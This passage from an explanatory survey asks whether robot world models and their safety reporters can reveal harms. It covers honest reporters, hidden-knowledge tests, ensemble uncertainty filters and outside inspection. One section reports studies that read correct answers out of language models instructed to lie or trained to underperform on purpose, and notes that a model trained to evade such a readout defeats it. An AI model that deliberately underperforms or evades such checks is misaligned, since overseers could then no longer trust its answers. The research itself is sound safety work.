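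The earlier example with 100 rollouts, 20 of them harmful, shows how little an honest answer may reveal. Suppose a reporter for each world model gives its best guess, as in Friedl and colleagues' definition. Under model A, 72% of the smaller group of 25 plans is harmful, so the reporter warns about all 25 and answers "no harm" for the other 75, two of which are harmful. Under model B, both groups are 20% harmful, so the reporter answers "no harm" for all 100 plans, including the 20 harmful ones. Both reporters are always honest, but "no harm" is wrong 3% of the time with model A and 20% of the time with model B.

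A best guess can also conceal a danger that the world model does represent. If the latent state indicates a 40% chance that a glass will break, the best guess to "Will the glass break?" is "no", and that counts as the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition of honesty because current language models mostly make plain assertions, but a safety reporter should give probabilities. The reporter would give 72% for some plans and 3% for others with model A, but 20% every time with model B. A viewer who asked model B's reporter about many plans might notice that the figure never changed.

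Even a probability of harm requires the world model to represent something that corresponds to the harm. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be when a question is about a variable that matches nothing in the model. A world model trained on colour images of a pan may have no variable for temperature, and a reporter attached to it might answer "no harm" only because the reporter's training data contained mostly safe plans.

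### Can a test separate hidden knowledge from missing knowledge?

Several studies of language models in 2026 tried to find out whether a model that gives a wrong answer has the right one internally. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, criticise an earlier method for being unable to make this distinction and propose a causal score. They add a small amount ε of a chosen pattern v to the model's activations, subtract the same amount in a second run, and measure how the probability P of the correct answer changes:

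score = [P(with +εv) − P(with −εv)] / 2ε

If the score exceeds 0.15, they conclude that the model has the knowledge. But calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer. Developers could use the method on recorded plans with known outcomes, but a viewer could not use it to find out whether a new plan is harmful.

A low score does not show that the knowledge is missing, either. When Park and colleagues examined the method's failures, the average score was 0.03 where the knowledge was truly absent, 0.08 where it was spread over several layers, and 0.11 where their tool for breaking activations into features had missed it. All three averages are below the threshold. High scores are ambiguous too, because a pattern that makes the word "Paris" more likely would raise the score for a question about the capital of France even in a model that had never learned the answer.

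*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its method adapts a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave language models multiple-choice questions and recorded their activations at the end of each option. Dingeto then calculated the average difference between the activations for the right and wrong options, using questions the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything. For a new question, the method treats the option whose activations point furthest in the direction of this difference as the one the model recognises.

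When Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers, this readout identified the right option 70 to 87% of the time. On questions the models could not answer, it was right 28 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also worked on a model trained to underperform. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge from a model, the readout's accuracy fell to about what it was on questions the model had never been able to answer.

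These percentages are averages over many questions, but a viewer needs a verdict on one plan. Dingeto also tested how well a detector could separate individual hidden answers from missing ones. Given one of each, it ranked the hidden answer higher 72 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The detector requires an unmodified copy of the model, and Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to evade the readout can defeat it. Some unlearned knowledge also returns after light retraining, so a low reading does not prove that all of the knowledge is gone.

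Any such test needs cases where the knowledge is certain to be missing. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly observe what a model knows, so it uses questions about invented people and things that no training data could have described. Robot engineers could create a similar control by filling opaque bottles at random and keeping touch readings out of the world model's input. If a readout still appeared to predict spills from the first colour image alone, it would be responding to something other than the bottle's contents.

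Dingeto's readout also requires a list of possible answers. For a robot, the list could be "the glass breaks" and "the glass stays whole", but someone would have to think of the glass in advance. Most world models also don't accept questions in words, so developers would have to build the comparison from rollouts with known outcomes. None of these studies tested a world model for robots or cars.

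In ordinary language models, missing knowledge seems to be a more common problem than unreported knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found almost no facts that a model had learned but did not state. At most 0.21% of the facts that counted as unknown appeared in a hedged answer. When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family lacked it too in 76 to 99% of cases, partly because no model had learned most of the facts in the test. Asking a second model would therefore often leave the same gap.

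The study also found that a probe could detect from a model's activations when the model lacked a fact. This is possible because the question names the subject, and the activations can differ between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. A world model that receives colour images of a pan gets no question naming a subject, and its latent state cannot distinguish two temperatures that produce the same images.

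## Can uncertainty warnings catch a harm the model does not represent?

A world model that cannot report a harm might still warn that its forecast is unreliable. The robot could then stop or ask for help, even if nobody knew what the danger was. Whether this works depends on why the forecast is unreliable.

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, as with the roll of a die, and remains even with a perfect model. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned. For example, a robot whose training data contain no glass objects may predict badly what happens when it grips one.

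To estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, developers often train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting values and sometimes in their share of the data. The models learn to make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ where data are sparse. The survey *World Models* (2026) therefore describes high disagreement as a sign that a model is extrapolating beyond its training data.

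Entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier, splits into the same two parts:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + disagreement

*JUCAL* (2026) explains that the uncertainty within each forecast is commonly used to estimate chance, and the disagreement between forecasts to estimate ignorance. Suppose five models put the probability of a spill at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their average forecast, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit, while the individual forecasts have an average entropy of 0.74 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.26 bits. If all five models had predicted 50%, the average forecast would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but the disagreement would be zero.

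### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A latent safety filter learns from a world model's rollouts, so it can learn to treat a dangerous action as safe if those rollouts are too optimistic. In a simulated car example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training data never showed the car entering a certain forbidden area. When a rollout took the car there, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place.

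Their method, UNISafe, treats high disagreement as a failure. It leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate ensemble, with five members in the robot tasks, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The disagreement u then enters the safety score alongside the failure classifier's score ℓ(z):

combined score = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or the disagreement exceeds ε. The filter then uses the reachability calculation described earlier to check whether the robot can still avoid both conditions, so the robot can turn back before it reaches an unfamiliar situation.

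Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on familiar trajectories, which limits false alarms. This calibration does not guarantee that the filter will flag unfamiliar trajectories, because the calibration data contain none.

In one test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives that never entered the failure area, yet the filter separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%. An uncertainty warning can therefore catch a harm that is absent from the training data, if the places or actions involved are also absent. But it can also flag unfamiliar places that are safe. In another version of the task, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty in safe areas outside the recorded region. A robot in a home would not have that information.

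In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Variant that does not separate ignorance from chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

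The variant in the last row had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left far more tasks unfinished. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore matters in practice, because a robot that stops for every chance event finishes few tasks.

They also tested a real robot arm on Jenga, where it had to remove a block without toppling the tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure. This is strong evidence that disagreement helps with clumsy or unusual movements, but replaying only failures does not show how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player.

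### When the models agree on a wrong forecast

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation can still produce a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on their simulated slippery patch, and its disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. They also replayed recordings of a real arm throwing a tomato into a bin. UNISafe responded well to an unusually forceful throw, which was an unfamiliar action. It responded much less when the camera images arrived late, probably because the old images still looked familiar.

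Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured this effect in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on top of the same frozen image encoder, changed the physics partway through 200 runs, and compared each run with an identical one without the change. The table shows how much each quantity grew or shrank for predictions one step ahead:

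| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Gap between prediction and next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the models' predictions became much worse but agreed more with one another. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when the researchers changed the lighting, which had no effect on the block.

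The predictors received three successive images but made almost no use of the block's movement between them. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, the errors hardly changed. Friction was the same throughout the training data, and the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. The encoder's latent states contained some evidence of the slippery floor, since a separate classifier could often detect it from them. The predictors did not use that evidence, so adding more predictors of the same kind would not help.

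The study covers one simulated task, and its three predictors were trained far less than the published model they imitate. But the published model also failed to account for the block's movement.

Disagreement is also less informative over the long rollouts that a plan preview shows. In the block task, its correlation with the actual error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after 15. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that Dreamer-type rollouts starting in unfamiliar situations tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, where disagreement shrank even as the prediction moved further from reality. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, so it may depend on the model's design.

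Disagreement between models can correctly rank forecasts by reliability and still understate their error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble of independently trained robot models on forecasts 100 steps ahead. The range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time.

### Drawing uncertainty on the preview

A video model can also learn to estimate its own errors and mark them on the picture. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, added a probe to a model that generates video from a robot's planned actions. For each small part of the video's latent representation, the probe estimates the probability q that the error is below a chosen limit. Training compares this estimate with the recorded video, where y is 1 if the error really was below the limit and 0 if not, and minimises the average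 of

(q − y)²

The penalty encourages calibrated estimates of q, the probability that a part is accurate. If parts of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when q is 0.7. The system then overlays the estimates on the video as colours, with red marking the regions where the model is unsure.

In one test, the generated video showed the robot picking up a carrot that had appeared from nowhere. The uncertainty warning marked the carrot in red, along with areas hidden behind the robot's arm. This helps someone checking a plan, because empty space in a preview looks the same whether the camera saw it or the model filled it in.

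Mei and colleagues tested the method on held-out recordings from two robot datasets, Bridge and DROID. They also recorded 50 new trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments on the gripper. On these, the method's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 7 on DROID.

Despite these averages, the red areas do not reliably mark the errors. A perfect indicator would have a correlation close to −1 between confidence and actual error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.37 for a version with a fixed error limit and −0.17 for a more flexible one. Generating several videos of the same plan and measuring how much they varied worked about as well but took more computation.

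*Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) produces a different kind of map that shows where a chosen point in the image may end up. In tasks such as lifting a block, the planner uses this map to prefer actions that are more likely to succeed. A developer could show the same map to a viewer, who would then see several possible positions of a glass instead of one.

Both methods describe uncertainty about what the camera will show. In the pan experiment, the predicted colour video could match the real one in every detail while the wax overheated, and nothing would make the overlay turn red.

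### Five models and an opaque bottle

Suppose half of all opaque bottles are full, and a robot spills rice whenever it tips a full one. Five models learn from the same camera images, in which full and empty bottles look alike. Predicting a 50% chance of a spill for every bottle gives the lowest training error, so all five models learn to do that.

The disagreement among the five forecasts is zero, although none of them is based on any information about the variable that decides the outcome. The entropy formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as chance, but the bottle's contents are already fixed, and a person could find out what they are by picking it up. More camera data would only bring the five forecasts closer to 50%.

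Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a related result. Suppose the bottles in a delivery are either all full or all empty, and the training data show them only unopened and standing on a shelf. More pictures of the shelf would never reveal whether the bottles are full, but tipping one could. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a mathematical version of this problem. During training, the networks' disagreement fell to about a thousandth of the true uncertainty, which did not change.

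Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more data of the same kind can remove from ignorance that only a different kind of data can remove. The robot also needs a different kind of data about the opaque bottles, and it has to weigh or feel every one because each may be full or empty.

The models in this example do give one useful warning, the 50% forecast itself. A filter could block any action with a spill probability that high, but it would also block pouring from the empty bottles. Real models may not give even this warning. In the rice experiment, the colour-only model often predicted a low risk just before a spill.

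### Harms that leave no record

Now suppose the robot's elbow scrapes a cabinet behind it while it pours. No camera covers the cabinet, the other sensors do not register the contact, and nobody adds the damage to the training labels. All five models predict a 0% chance of damage, so there is no disagreement between them to serve as a warning, and no 50% forecast either.

Comparing predictions with later observations, as Cao and Bansal do to adjust their safety margin, can help with the bottle. If the model predicts a clean table and rice appears on it, the gap grows. The warning comes too late to prevent that spill, but it can make the robot more careful afterwards. Khan and Šiljak found that this kind of comparison flagged 85% of the runs with a sudden shove, while disagreement flagged 6%.

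With the cabinet, as with the overheating wax, the next images can look exactly as predicted, so this gap stays small. A longer record does not help either. After 10,000 runs, the log would show no damage even if the robot had scraped the cabinet every time, so a clean log is not evidence that the cabinet is unharmed.

### Evidence from outside the system

Wang and colleagues note that an evaluation is more useful when the evaluator is independent of the system it judges, and that components that share data can fail together. A second world model trained on the same recordings is therefore a poor check on the cabinet. It would be much better for a person to inspect the kitchen before and after a week of use, including the places the robot's sensors do not cover.

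Developers can also run trials with instruments that the robot does not use, such as force sensors on the furniture or cameras behind the arm. In the pan experiment, a small documented example, an infrared camera that the colour-only filter could not read showed the wax overheating. But such instruments measure only what someone already suspects. A broad inspection for scratches, smells, noise and complaints is more likely to find something nobody expected.

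Incident reports can reveal harms that the developers did not stage or foresee. The Cruise crash in San Francisco, for example, led to a recall of the software. The people affected need a way to report harm to the developers, because a robot cannot report damage it did not register. These reports also come after someone has suffered the harm.

Until such evidence exists, developers can limit what the robot may do unsupervised. A cap on the arm's force reduces damage to a cabinet whether or not the model represents the cabinet. A rule that a person must be present near children or hot liquids also works regardless of the robot's confidence. Developers could relax these limits as inspected trials accumulate, but they would need many trials. If 300 independent trials under the same conditions cause no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that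 bound holds only if the inspectors would have noticed the harm.
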